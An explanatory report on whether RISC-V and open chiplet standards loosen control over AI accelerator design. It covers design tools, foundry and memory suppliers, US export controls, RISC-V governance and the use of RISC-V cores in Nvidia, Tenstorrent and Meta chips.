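# RISC-V, open chiplet standards and control over AI chip design

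## What goes into an AI accelerator and who can withhold it

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Only a few companies make accelerators in large numbers, and those companies depend on suppliers that often have at most two serious rivals.

Two open standards have raised the hope, and in Washington the worry, that this could change. RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an instruction set, the specification of the commands a processor accepts, and anyone may implement it without a licence. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is a standard for linking chiplets, small pieces of silicon that share a package and work as one chip. The question is whether the two let many new firms build competitive accelerators without chip-design intellectual property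 that a government or a dominant supplier could withhold. That depends on what else an accelerator needs, which this section illustrates with an imaginary start-up that wants to bring one to market.

### A document, a design and an object

The start-up first needs an instruction set architecture, or ISA. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three leading ones: x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD; Arm, from the British company of that name; and RISC-V, which a Swiss non-profit maintains. The first two are proprietary. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, even large firms license them for their general-purpose processors, AMD from Intel and Apple from Arm.

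Makers of specialised AI chips can also write their own ISA, as CSET notes Nvidia and AMD typically do. So the need for an ISA licence, the one requirement RISC-V clearly removes, never kept most companies out of AI chips.

The RISC-V standard defines instructions but does not include a chip design. It specifies, for example, that one particular pattern of 32 ones and zeros means "add the numbers in registers 1 and 2 and put the sum in register 3" (a register is a small storage slot inside the processor). It does not specify how to build the circuit that does the adding. A core is a working processor design that implements the ISA. One team might design a small washing-machine core that finishes each instruction before it starts the next, while another might design a large server core that works on dozens at once. Both cores run the same program and get the same sum, but at very different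 speeds and costs. A chip is the piece of silicon that a factory makes from a finished design, usually with many cores and other circuits on it.

Each of the three has to be withheld in a different way. The owner of a core can refuse to license it and a customs officer can stop a chip, but a published document is much harder to hold back. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, states in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* that the rules do not cover technology available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. CSIS adds that a firm's sensitive intellectual property goes into its own implementation of RISC-V and never has to pass through the standards body.

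### Designing the chip

Once the start-up has chosen an ISA, it needs a core. It can design one, use an open one or pay for one. It also needs many circuits that have little to do with its own ideas, such as the blocks that connect to memory or to neighbouring chips. Most firms buy these as design IP, which means ready-made circuit blocks and the rights to use them. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts annual design IP sales at about $1.7 billion for Synopsys and over $0.7 billion for Cadence, both American companies. Other sellers include Arm and Rambus.

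This stage has more sellers than most later ones, but customers have fewer to choose from once they pick a factory, because many blocks have to be designed for a specific manufacturing process. When Synopsys had no blocks ready for Intel's 18A process, Cadence won the early orders.

Synopsys and Cadence also dominate the next input, electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to design and check chips. Together with Siemens EDA they hold over 85% of the market, by the estimate of Kundojjala and colleagues, who describe the route from code to silicon roughly as follows:

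1. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware language such as Verilog.
2. A synthesis tool translates the description into small standard circuits that the chosen factory knows how to make. One Synopsys product has about 84% of this step.
3. A place-and-route tool positions the circuits and runs billions of wires between them, over dozens of attempts and two or three months.
4. Sign-off tools check timing and power, and a Siemens program called Calibre, with over 85% of its niche, checks the layout against the factory's rules. At the 3-nanometre generation there are more than 25,000 of those.
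5. The designer sends the finished files to the factory, a moment the industry calls tape-out.

All this takes 12 to 24 months for an advanced chip, and most of that time goes into verification, which means proving that the design does what it should. A mistake that isn't caught before manufacturing costs $50–100 million and takes six to twelve months to fix.

The start-up cannot easily avoid the three vendors, even if a cheaper tool exists. Factories specify which sign-off software their customers must use, and replacing a tool early in the sequence means rerunning every later step. The start-up could hire a design house such as Broadcom or Marvell, which holds EDA licences for its clients, but the design house would then be the one signing contracts with the same three vendors.

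### Making the chip

Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. TSMC of Taiwan took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% in the same survey, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares include many older, simpler chips. The research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes that accelerators use, so the start-up has close to a single supplier.

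An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had about 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). These shares total 101% because of rounding. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate that the investment firm Bernstein based on Korean export statistics (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The two Korean firms compete with each other, but a buyer that both refuse to supply has only one other major supplier, Micron.

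Packaging then joins the processor and memory. The leading method for accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which Epoch AI describes as a way to integrate several chiplets and HBM stacks on a single base. According to Epoch, the foundry makes the processor silicon about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before it ships.

CoWoS capacity grew from some 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, but almost all of it still went to established customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. The estimates are based on revenue and assumed prices, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were well off. A newcomer in 2025 was more likely to run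 short of memory and packaging than of silicon, even if no supplier refused to sell to it, because four large buyers were ahead of it in the queue.

The last input is software. Programmers rarely write instructions for an accelerator directly. They rely on compilers, which translate their code into the chip's own instructions, and on libraries of finely tuned routines. Nvidia has developed its version, CUDA, for almost two decades, and it serves Nvidia's own chips. The start-up cannot order an equivalent from a supplier, so it must write most of its own software or persuade others to help. A company can fail for lack of this software even if no export controls apply to it.

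The ISA, the core, other design IP and EDA are inputs to chip design. Such an input is a design chokepoint when few suppliers control it and could withhold it. Foundry capacity, HBM, packaging and the machines that foundries buy can be production chokepoints in the same way. RISC-V and UCIe are design standards and do not provide manufacturing capacity.

### How a government withholds an input

Three terms cover most of what the United States does here.

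- An export licence is permission from BIS, which a seller must obtain before it exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled item.
- The Entity List is the BIS register of organisations and people to whom nobody may send specified items without such a licence.
- The foreign direct product rule (really a family of rules) brings goods from abroad under US jurisdiction if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is.

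The last of these extends Washington's reach to factories in Taiwan and Korea, since hardly any advanced plant runs without American equipment. *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of BIS answers to exporters, confirms that the version for certain firms on the Entity List applies to unfinished wafers as well as finished ones. A foreign wafer maker that knows such a firm is a party to the deal needs a US licence even to ship the wafer to another chip manufacturer. Whether other goods under US jurisdiction need a licence depends on the item, the destination and the customer.

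American restrictions, most of them aimed at China, now affect nearly every input on the start-up's list. The ISA is the main exception. CSET found that the controls in place after the October 2023 round covered hardware, and chip architectures only in narrow circumstances. In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM, including some made in foreign factories, and on three types of software for developing or producing advanced chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that the same package extended controls to more equipment for making HBM and for advanced packaging, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

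Foundries have also become checkpoints, because they must presume that certain advanced chips belong to a controlled class unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status. A new designer without that status could still run into the rule when it places an order, even if it uses an open ISA, open cores and a standard chiplet link.

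### A strong claim and a weak one

Enthusiasts and alarmed legislators sometimes agree on what open standards do and disagree only on whether that is good. In the strong form of this view, open standards let many firms build competitive accelerators that no company or government can block, because RISC-V replaces the licensed instruction set and UCIe lets a small firm combine its own chiplet with those of other firms.

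The weak form of the claim is that open standards remove the need for one licence among a chip designer's many dependencies. The designer saves money and gains some freedom, and one supplier can no longer refuse to license to it. The designer still depends on the same EDA vendors, the same foundry and the same three memory makers.

The strong claim is much harder to prove than the weak one. An accelerator needs all of its inputs, so a free instruction set does not help a firm that cannot buy HBM. The strong claim therefore requires a substitute for every input that someone could withhold. The resulting chip must also be good enough to sell against Nvidia's. The weak claim requires only that the licence mattered to somebody. It clearly did for general-purpose processors, but this still has to be shown for AI chips, whose leading designers already wrote their own instruction sets.

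### Why it matters that the suppliers are few

Many proposals for governing AI start from hardware because accelerators are physical objects made in a handful of plants, and officials can count them, tax them or stop them at a border. Trained models and research papers are harder to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, reports in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that export policy has focused on chips partly out of concern about how those with AI uses could help adversaries and their militaries.

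The policy works only while the suppliers are few and friendly. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that American companies now control chip design, partners such as TSMC control manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms control the production of chipmaking equipment. With so few companies involved, a rule imposed on one foundry affects nearly every chip designer in the world. A foundry with few customers can also vet each one more thoroughly.

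Of these holds, the one on manufacturing looks the firmest. Khawam stresses that, besides lagging in design, China cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quotes, calls the lack of access to such chips and the inability to make them at scale "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". In January 2026 BIS opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 in China, capped at half of the chip's US sales. Even under the cap, Chinese buyers could have acquired nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese plants that year. If that is right, better access to design property would not by itself have closed the gap.

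Some in Washington do not want to use this power to the full. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued that strict controls had handed market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and that America keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. His critics reply that the chips would give China the computing power it lacks. Both sides assume that refusing to sell to customers gives them a reason to look elsewhere, and in EDA they have begun to do so. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding a recent acquisition, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year as restrictions tightened and local vendors gained ground in tools for older processes. Its management acknowledged that "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives," which they usually found from Chinese vendors.

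## How an open instruction set removes a licence

Customers refused by a supplier look for alternatives, in processor designs as in EDA tools. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not license its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export. RISC-V would give a firm in Alibaba's position the right to design an equivalent core. The firm would still have to do the design work itself, because RISC-V International, the body that maintains the standard, gives away an instruction set and not the finished core that Alibaba wanted.

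### What Arm and x86 licences permit

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. A core licence lets a customer build chips containing a processor core that Arm has designed and tested. The customer decides how many cores to use and what to place around them, but generally cannot change the core itself. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own core, as Apple does, provided it runs Arm's instructions correctly.

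Arm usually charges an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip sold. It negotiates prices privately, so outsiders rarely know them. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* cites these continuing charges, along with Arm's limits on customisation, to explain why Qualcomm, a long-standing Arm customer, is working with Google on a RISC-V chip for wearable devices. A few cents per chip matter a good deal in a cheap product that sells in the millions, but much less beside the cost of designing an accelerator.

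It is harder for a newcomer to build chips with x86, because Intel and AMD publish the instructions but do not offer a general licence to design x86 cores. The x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *ACE v2 / AVX10.3 Architecture Specification* (2026), released in October, describes new matrix instructions in enough detail for a programmer to use them. Anyone may republish the document unaltered and write software for the x86 products it covers. Intel and AMD grant no other rights in it, so a start-up would have no licence to build a chip that runs the same instructions. They also warn that export-control law may apply to the document itself.

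Engineers can read the specifications for both x86 and RISC-V, but only RISC-V comes with permission to build chips that use it. According to its *Copyright and license information* page, RISC-V International publishes its newest server specification under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. The licence covers copyright but not patents, so a start-up could still infringe a patent on a particular circuit, whichever instruction set it used.

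### A small base that stays fixed

RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, which dates the project to 18 May 2010. It is called RISC-V because it was the university's fifth major design in the RISC style ("reduced instruction set computing", which favours simple instructions). According to RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the instruction manual, the designers first wanted it for research and teaching, and later hoped that industry would adopt it too.

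RISC-V's designers kept the compulsory part small. Every RISC-V processor must implement one of four base instruction sets, which differ in the width of their addresses and the number of their registers. RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* specifies only 40 instructions for the common 32-bit base. These instructions load and store data, add, compare, and jump from one part of a program to another, while multiplication is optional.

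Everything else comes as an extension, an optional group of instructions on top of the base. "M" adds multiplication and division, "F" and "D" add arithmetic with fractions at two levels of precision, and "V" adds vectors. RISC-V International aims to keep the base and each standard extension constant. It does not revise an extension after ratifying it, and it puts new features into further extensions, whereas other makers of instruction sets tend to issue a new version of the whole set as they add features. A company that spends years writing software for the base therefore runs little risk that the standards body will later change the instructions its software uses.

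Of the RISC-V extensions finished so far, the vector extension, which RISC-V International ratified in 2021, matters most for AI. A vector instruction performs the same operation on many numbers at once. With some older designs, such as Intel's AVX-512, programmers have to write for one fixed vector width. RISC-V lets the chip's maker choose the width, and a program checks at each step how many numbers the hardware can take. Suppose a program adds two lists of 1,000 32-bit numbers. The same program file needs 125 rounds on a chip with 256-bit registers, which handles eight pairs at a time, and 32 rounds on a chip with 1,024-bit registers, which handles 32 pairs at a time.

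RISC-V also leaves room for instructions that no committee has approved. In the ordinary 32-bit format, the last seven bits of an instruction form its opcode, which identifies the family the instruction belongs to. There are 32 families, and RISC-V International's *Extending RISC-V* designates four for private use. Future standard extensions will avoid two of these, custom-0 and custom-1. A possible 128-bit version of RISC-V may use the other two.

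### Matrix instructions have no settled standard

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and RISC-V is least complete in this area. Task groups have been working on several approaches, which differ mainly in where the chip stores the numbers while multiplying them.

- The dot-product extensions use the existing vector registers and add no new storage. In one proposal that SemiWiki describes, a single instruction computes eight dot products. If the registers hold 1,024 bits and the inputs are 8-bit numbers, each dot product takes 128 multiplications, so the instruction performs 1,024 of them but writes only eight 32-bit results.
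- The Integrated Matrix Extension (IME) also reuses the vector registers, but treats them as tiles, or small blocks, of a matrix.
- The Vector Matrix Extension (VME) takes its inputs from vector registers and adds new registers in which the results accumulate.
- The Attached Matrix Extension (AME) describes a more separate matrix unit with storage of its own.

None of the last three was a finished standard by the summer of 2026. In April, LLVM (2026), an open-source compiler project, labelled its support for IME's integer instructions "experimental" because they were unratified. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records that the group working on AME approved a package of instructions by 17 votes to 1 in September 2025, but recalled a vote on data types that December to seek a more flexible design. In July 2026 the group received another year to finish. The dot-product extensions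 were closer to ratification, having gained the architecture review committee's approval in November 2025.

The minutes of RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026) record that Guy Lemieux, who represents individual and community members on the technical steering committee, argued that IME and VME were similar enough to split the software ecosystem. Others replied that VME's extra registers allow performance that IME cannot match. Lemieux wanted the VME group to examine whether the two could converge, but the committee did not accept a clause that would have required it. A Qualcomm engineer pointed out that RISC-V was already behind schedule on matrix extensions, which was one reason for haste.

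In 2026, a start-up that wanted its accelerator's RISC-V cores to control a powerful matrix unit had to use an unfinished standard or invent its own instructions.

### One private instruction, bit by bit

Suppose the start-up chooses to invent one and calls it `mmul`. A 32-bit instruction is far too short to contain two matrices, or even their addresses in memory. It can, however, name registers that hold those addresses. RISC-V already has a layout for instructions that read two registers and write to a third, and `mmul x10, x11, x12` could fill it in like this:

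| Bits | Field | Value | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–25 | funct7 | 0000001 | Start a matrix multiply |
| 24–20 | rs2 | 01100 | Register 12 holds the address for the result |
| 19–15 | rs1 | 01011 | Register 11 holds the address of a description of both input matrices |
| 14–12 | funct3 | 000 | The inputs are 8-bit integers |
| 11–7 | rd | 01010 | Register 10 will receive a job number |
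| 6–0 | opcode | 0001011 | The custom-0 family |

Read from left to right, the fields form the hexadecimal number 02C5850B. RISC-V International fixes the layout and the opcode for custom-0, while the start-up chooses what the other values mean. The two "funct" fields total ten bits, enough for 1,024 operations under custom-0. An ordinary addition of the same registers would differ only in its opcode and in having zeros in funct7.

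RISC-V does not supply the circuits that carry out the new instruction, so the hardware team has to build them. The team must extend the core's decoder, the circuit that interprets each instruction, to recognise the new pattern and send the contents of registers 11 and 12 to the matrix unit. It must also build the matrix unit, including a grid of multipliers, local memory and the circuits that fetch data. The unit must return a job number so that the program can do other work and check later whether the result is ready. It must also report bad addresses and prevent one program from reading another's memory.

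The first software task is to make the assembler, the tool that turns instruction names into numbers, translate `mmul` with these registers into 02C5850B. This is easy, and the widely used GNU assembler already handles several makers' private instructions, which Sourceware's *RISC-V Custom (Vendor-Defined) Extensions* lists. Next, the start-up needs a function that programmers can call from a language such as C. The hardest part is a compiler that finds matrix multiplications in an AI model, cuts large matrices into pieces that fit the unit's memory, and orders the work so that the multipliers are rarely idle.

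RISC-V still saves the start-up some work. Existing RISC-V compilers need no changes to translate the loops, memory accesses and error checks in its program, because the private instruction does not conflict with any standard one. If the company invented its own instruction set, it would have to write that part of the compiler as well.

### A free document and an expensive core

Designing a fast core takes much more work than adding a new instruction. The core has to predict which way a program will branch, keep many instructions in progress at once and fetch data before the program needs it, without ever producing a wrong answer. The specification leaves all of this to the designers.

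Chips that implement the same extension can therefore perform very differently. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares four RISC-V platforms that have the ratified vector extension with Grace, Nvidia's Arm-based server processor, on standard scientific-computing benchmarks. Vector instructions brought large gains over processing one number at a time, but each chip still had problems specific to its hardware. The researchers, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, still see hurdles to clear before RISC-V becomes a mainstay of high-performance computing.

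The work also takes time. The Chinese company SpacemiT needed about three years to develop its V100 server chip, its chief executive says in *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (2026), a Securities Daily article by Jia Li. In the same article, Rong Zhicheng, a co-founder of another Chinese RISC-V firm, estimates that adapting and tuning the software for a high-end processor can by itself take more than a year. Rong adds that design software cannot quickly make up for a lack of engineering experience.

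A firm can shorten this work by starting from someone else's core. The options compare with Arm's roughly as follows:

| Starting point | Work left for the firm | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Arm core licence | Fit the core into a chip | Arm, or a government that controls the export |
| Arm architecture licence | Design and verify a core | Arm, or a government that controls the export |
| RISC-V specification | Design and verify a core | Nobody |
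| Open RISC-V core | Check the core, adapt it and perhaps speed it up | Nobody, once the design is public |
| Paid RISC-V core | Fit the core into a chip | The seller, or a government that controls the export |

Open cores vary widely in size and performance. The smallest fit into 125 of a programmable chip's basic logic cells, according to ServeTheHome's *Update on RISC-V Standards and Adoption at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which reports a talk by the American core designer SiFive. XiangShan, a Chinese project at the other end of the range, aims for server performance. An open licence lets a firm inspect and change a core, but the firm still has to do its own verification.

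A customer who pays for a core also buys testing and support. In August 2026, SiFive also introduced a complete server on which customers can try out their software before they commit to making a chip (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). The server is meant to win customers for SiFive's cores.

Legally, a paid RISC-V core can be as easy to withhold as an Arm one. A government that blocked the sale of a fast Arm core could try to block an equally fast one from SiFive. In practice, a RISC-V customer has more sellers to choose from, including SiFive, Andes of Taiwan and Alibaba, which makes the XuanTie cores. If they all refused, the customer could still hire engineers to design a core without anyone's permission, and keep using much of its software. Arm's customers can get the right to use its instruction set only from Arm.

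Some of the richest technology companies have preferred to buy RISC-V design expertise. Qualcomm acquired the core designer Ventana in December 2025, and another designer, Rivos, had joined Meta by February 2026. Both buyers could already use the specification for free, which suggests that experienced design teams are the scarcer input.

### How private instructions split the software

Chipmakers can define their own instructions, as with `mmul`, so the number 02C5850B might start an encryption routine or cause an error on another company's chip. A program that uses the instruction runs only on chips that implement it the same way, and a customer who writes a lot of such programs becomes dependent on one chipmaker again. Engineers call the wider problem fragmentation.

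TMTPost blames fragmentation for the slow spread of RISC-V in servers. Chipmakers added private instructions and combined design IP in different ways, so makers of operating systems and compilers had to adapt their products to each chip. According to the outlet, this led to many prototypes but few commercial sales. At an industry summit in China in October 2026, Meng Jianyi, the chief scientist of Alibaba's research academy, called the fragmentation a passing stage but expected common standards to take a long time to reach products.

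SiFive describes RISC-V's fragmentation as diversity. In its Hot Chips talk, the company pointed out that Intel and AMD use different specifications for running virtual machines, and that Arm has issued four distinct vector designs where RISC-V has one. It also counted about 200 RISC-V extensions, compared with about 400 for 64-bit Arm and 800 for 64-bit x86. SiFive sells RISC-V cores, so it has a commercial interest in making this case. The comparison is fair for vectors, where RISC-V settled on one design early, but less reassuring for matrices.

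The main remedy is the profile, a list of extensions that every conforming chip must include. RVA23, which RISC-V International ratified in October 2024, is the current major profile for processors that run systems such as Linux and Android. It requires the vector extension and the hypervisor extension, which helps one machine run several operating systems in isolation from one another. A software company can compile a program once for RVA23 and expect it to run on any maker's conforming processor.

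But RVA23 covers only the processor core. Servers also have to find their devices, start an operating system and report faults, and two makers could follow RVA23 but do these things in incompatible ways. RISC-V International therefore wrote a second standard for whole machines, the server platform specification, and presented it at its European summit in June 2026. According to the specification's *Introduction*, operating-system makers should be able to ship one binary image for all conforming servers.

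RISC-V International's *Server Platform Hardware Rules* set requirements for RISC-V servers. The processor must support RVA23 and seven further extensions, including a source of random numbers for start-up. The firmware must follow a common boot procedure and check digital signatures before it runs the first software. The machine must also have a security subsystem isolated from the main processor. The rules only recommend some other features, including booting over a network and a way to prove to a remote user that the machine is trustworthy.

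Much of the surrounding industry still assumes that computers use x86 processors. Many graphics and network cards, for example, carry start-up software written only for x86. RISC-V International advises server makers to include an emulator, a program that imitates an x86 processor, so that RISC-V machines can use those cards without waiting for new drivers.

Neither standard bans private instructions, and the server specification explicitly allows makers to add their own features. Neither specifies a chip's speed or, most importantly for accelerators, includes a matrix instruction. The same Linux distribution can now run on different RISC-V servers, but the finely tuned code that runs a neural network on a matrix unit still has to match that particular unit.

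### Who decides, and why from Switzerland

RISC-V International, which is open to companies, universities and individuals, has more than 4,000 members in some 70 countries, according to CSIS. Its *RISC-V Specs Under Development* page sets out six stages for a new specification, from planning to publication. Members review the draft once it is stable, and an architecture committee checks whether it is ready. The public then has 30 days to comment before the technical steering committee votes and the board of directors gives final approval.

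The steering committee froze the text of the server platform specification in early February 2026, which ruled out all but critical changes, and public review ran from 6 February to 7 March. In the vote that closed on 7 April, 16 members approved it, none objected and three abstained, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*. The final version, RISC-V International's *The RISC-V Server Platform* (2026), carries a ratification date of 6 May.

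No single company controls these votes. The steering committee listed 30 voting seats in February 2026, held by Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and the Brazilian science ministry, among others. Intel had left the organisation by then. The mix of American and Chinese firms is normal for a standards body, but it has made some members of the US Congress uneasy.

The RISC-V Foundation, the American non-profit that first oversaw the standard, moved to Switzerland in 2020. According to CSIS, it moved to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. US export rules did not cover the published specification, but meetings and unpublished drafts carried more legal risk because they bring American engineers together with people from sanctioned companies. The organisation's American members must still obey US law despite the move.

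## What RISC-V does inside an AI accelerator

Nvidia votes on RISC-V International's steering committee. According to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024), RISC-V cores in Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it sells as AI accelerators) control the cores that do the arithmetic, which use their own instruction set instead of RISC-V.

Some members of Congress feared that RISC-V would undermine export controls on AI chips. In response, CSET pointed to such in-house instruction sets and concluded that RISC-V "doesn't present a threat, yet". The "yet" refers to the possibility that Washington might one day control general-purpose processors too, in which case an open instruction set could help Chinese firms design their own.

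Accelerator makers can design their own instruction sets because AI developers mostly work in a framework such as PyTorch and leave the chip's instructions to a compiler. A chipmaker can change those instructions from one generation to the next, provided it also updates the compiler. A server processor, by contrast, has to run programs that customers already have in compiled form, usually for x86 or Arm. CSIS lists software compatibility, lower cost and proven reliability as reasons why makers of such processors adopt an existing instruction set.

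CSET's argument holds for the arithmetic. But an accelerator also contains processors that start it up, move its data and schedule its work, and most accelerators depend on a host computer. RISC-V cores do all of these jobs in current products. The share of the arithmetic they do ranges from none in Nvidia's GPUs to nearly all in some research chips.

### Nvidia's controllers

Nvidia used to give the control jobs to Falcon, a small 32-bit processor of its own design, and estimates that it shipped about three billion Falcon processors. It needed 64 bits, so it began switching to RISC-V in 2016. Each Nvidia chip now typically contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and the company shipped more than a billion of these cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), which summarises a talk by an Nvidia vice president.

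The most important of these controllers is the GPU system processor, or GSP. When a program on the server wants to use the GPU, the work passes through it roughly like this:

1. The program asks Nvidia's driver, the software that connects the operating system to the GPU, for something such as a block of memory.
2. The driver sends the GSP a high-level command. In the older arrangement, the driver had to set the GPU's many control registers itself.
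3. The GSP translates the command into settings for the right parts of the chip.
4. Nvidia's own cores run the calculation.

The GSP can also divide one GPU among several virtual machines and isolate them from one another, which matters to cloud companies that rent out GPUs. The GSP does none of the neural network's matrix arithmetic.

RISC-V has a larger role in the Deep Learning Accelerator, a separate unit that Nvidia builds into some of its AI chips. Dedicated circuits still do the unit's matrix multiplications, but a RISC-V vector processor with 1,024-bit registers runs most of a neural network's other layers, and a simpler 32-bit RISC-V core controls the unit.

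### Five small cores around a matrix engine

Tenstorrent, which designs both RISC-V processors and AI accelerators, uses RISC-V far more visibly. Its Blackhole chip is a grid of up to 140 identical tiles called Tensix, of which 120 work on the cards it sells. Each tile has about 1.5 megabytes of memory, five small RISC-V cores, which Tenstorrent calls "baby" cores, and a co-processor that does the heavy arithmetic. Brown and Arshad (2026), in *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture*, describe what each part does. To multiply two blocks of numbers, a tile goes through these steps:

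1. One baby core fetches the two blocks from the card's main memory into the tile's own memory.
2. A second baby core tells the co-processor's "unpacker" to copy the blocks into the co-processor's input registers and convert them to the right number format.
3. A third tells the matrix unit to multiply them. The results go into another set of registers.
4. A fourth tells the "packer" to convert the results and write them back to the tile's memory.
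5. The fifth sends the results to main memory or to another tile.

The cores work at the same time on different blocks, so the third can start one multiplication while the first fetches the numbers for a later one. Buffers between the steps make a core wait until its input is ready.

The numbers being processed never pass through the three cores that direct the co-processor, because that would slow the co-processor down. *Exploring Fast Fourier Transforms on the Tenstorrent Wormhole* (2025) reports that the matrix unit in Blackhole's predecessor performs 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions per clock cycle. Even if all five baby cores also did one calculation per cycle, which is not their purpose, they would add five operations to the matrix unit's 4,096, or about 0.1%.

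The baby cores send instructions to the co-processor through a private RISC-V extension called `.ttinsn`, a real counterpart to the hypothetical `mmul`. These instructions belong to a second instruction set, unrelated to RISC-V, that Tenstorrent wrote for the co-processor. A rival could copy the RISC-V part of a Tensix tile from public specifications but would still lack the matrix engine.

Tenstorrent has nevertheless published its software and detailed documentation of that second instruction set. Brown and Arshad, at the University of Edinburgh, used both, along with measurements on real cards, to build a working simulator without inside knowledge. RISC-V's licence does not require a company to publish anything about its own extensions, so customers have this information because Tenstorrent chose to publish it.

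### Meta's cores do about 3% of the arithmetic

Meta's in-house accelerators, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) family, have a similar design, but their RISC-V cores do some of the arithmetic. The second-generation chip has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each contains two RISC-V cores and a set of fixed-function units, circuits that each do one type of job, such as multiplying matrices, adding up partial results or rearranging data.

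According to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan et al., 2026), Meta's compiler assigns work to fixed-function units whenever they can handle it, because they are fastest. The RISC-V cores send commands to these units early, so that the next ones are waiting when a unit becomes free. Each processing element has two cores, mainly because one might not issue commands fast enough. One of them also supports the standard RISC-V vector extension and runs the "long tail" of less common operations for which Meta built no special circuit.

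With 16-bit numbers, the RISC-V vector cores have about 3% of the matrix engines' peak speed (Meta, 2024). The matrix engines can reach 177 teraflops (trillion arithmetic operations per second) and the vector cores 5.53. The first-generation chip had almost the same ratio, with 51.2 teraflops for the matrix engines and 1.6 for the vector cores.

A small share of the arithmetic can take up much of the time. Suppose 97% of a model's operations run on the matrix engines and 3% on the vector cores, with both working at full speed. The vector cores are 32 times slower, so the two parts take about the same time. A designer who relies on RISC-V for the unusual operations therefore has to keep them rare or build more special-purpose circuits.

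Meta also uses RISC-V in the newer MTIA 300 to manage communication between chips. The chip has 16 "message engines", each with a RISC-V core that coordinates transfers and a separate circuit that adds up numbers arriving from other chips. GPUs often use the same hardware for communication and calculation. Meta (2026) reports that heavy communication slows MTIA 300's matrix multiplications by less than 0.5%, compared with more than 20% on some GPUs. The comparison is Meta's own, and Meta designed the chip for recommendation models, which need unusually heavy communication.

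Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026, according to its *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), and was preparing three further generations for generative AI.

### The host processor

A conventional accelerator needs a host processor to run a data centre's software. The host runs the operating system, loads the model, copies data to the accelerator, starts programs on it and collects the results. The host usually does little of the model's arithmetic, but it sometimes does more. For example, Meta pairs each MTIA 300 accelerator with one host processor, which can do some of the calculations that update a model during training.

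RISC-V competes directly with Arm and x86 only as the host processor, because the host has to run ordinary software. Blackhole has 16 larger RISC-V cores that can run Linux and 752 small ones that cannot, according to ServeTheHome's *Tenstorrent Blackhole and Metalium For Standalone AI Processing*. The larger cores let the chip work as a standalone computer in principle, but the minimum requirements in Tenstorrent's *Blackhole™ PCIe Cards* still include an x86 processor in the machine that holds the card.

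The European Processor Initiative, a publicly funded programme to make Europe less dependent on foreign processors, also chose RISC-V for its accelerators but not for its main host processors. Those general-purpose processors, from the company SiPearl, use Arm. Some of the accelerators can, however, run Linux and work without a host.

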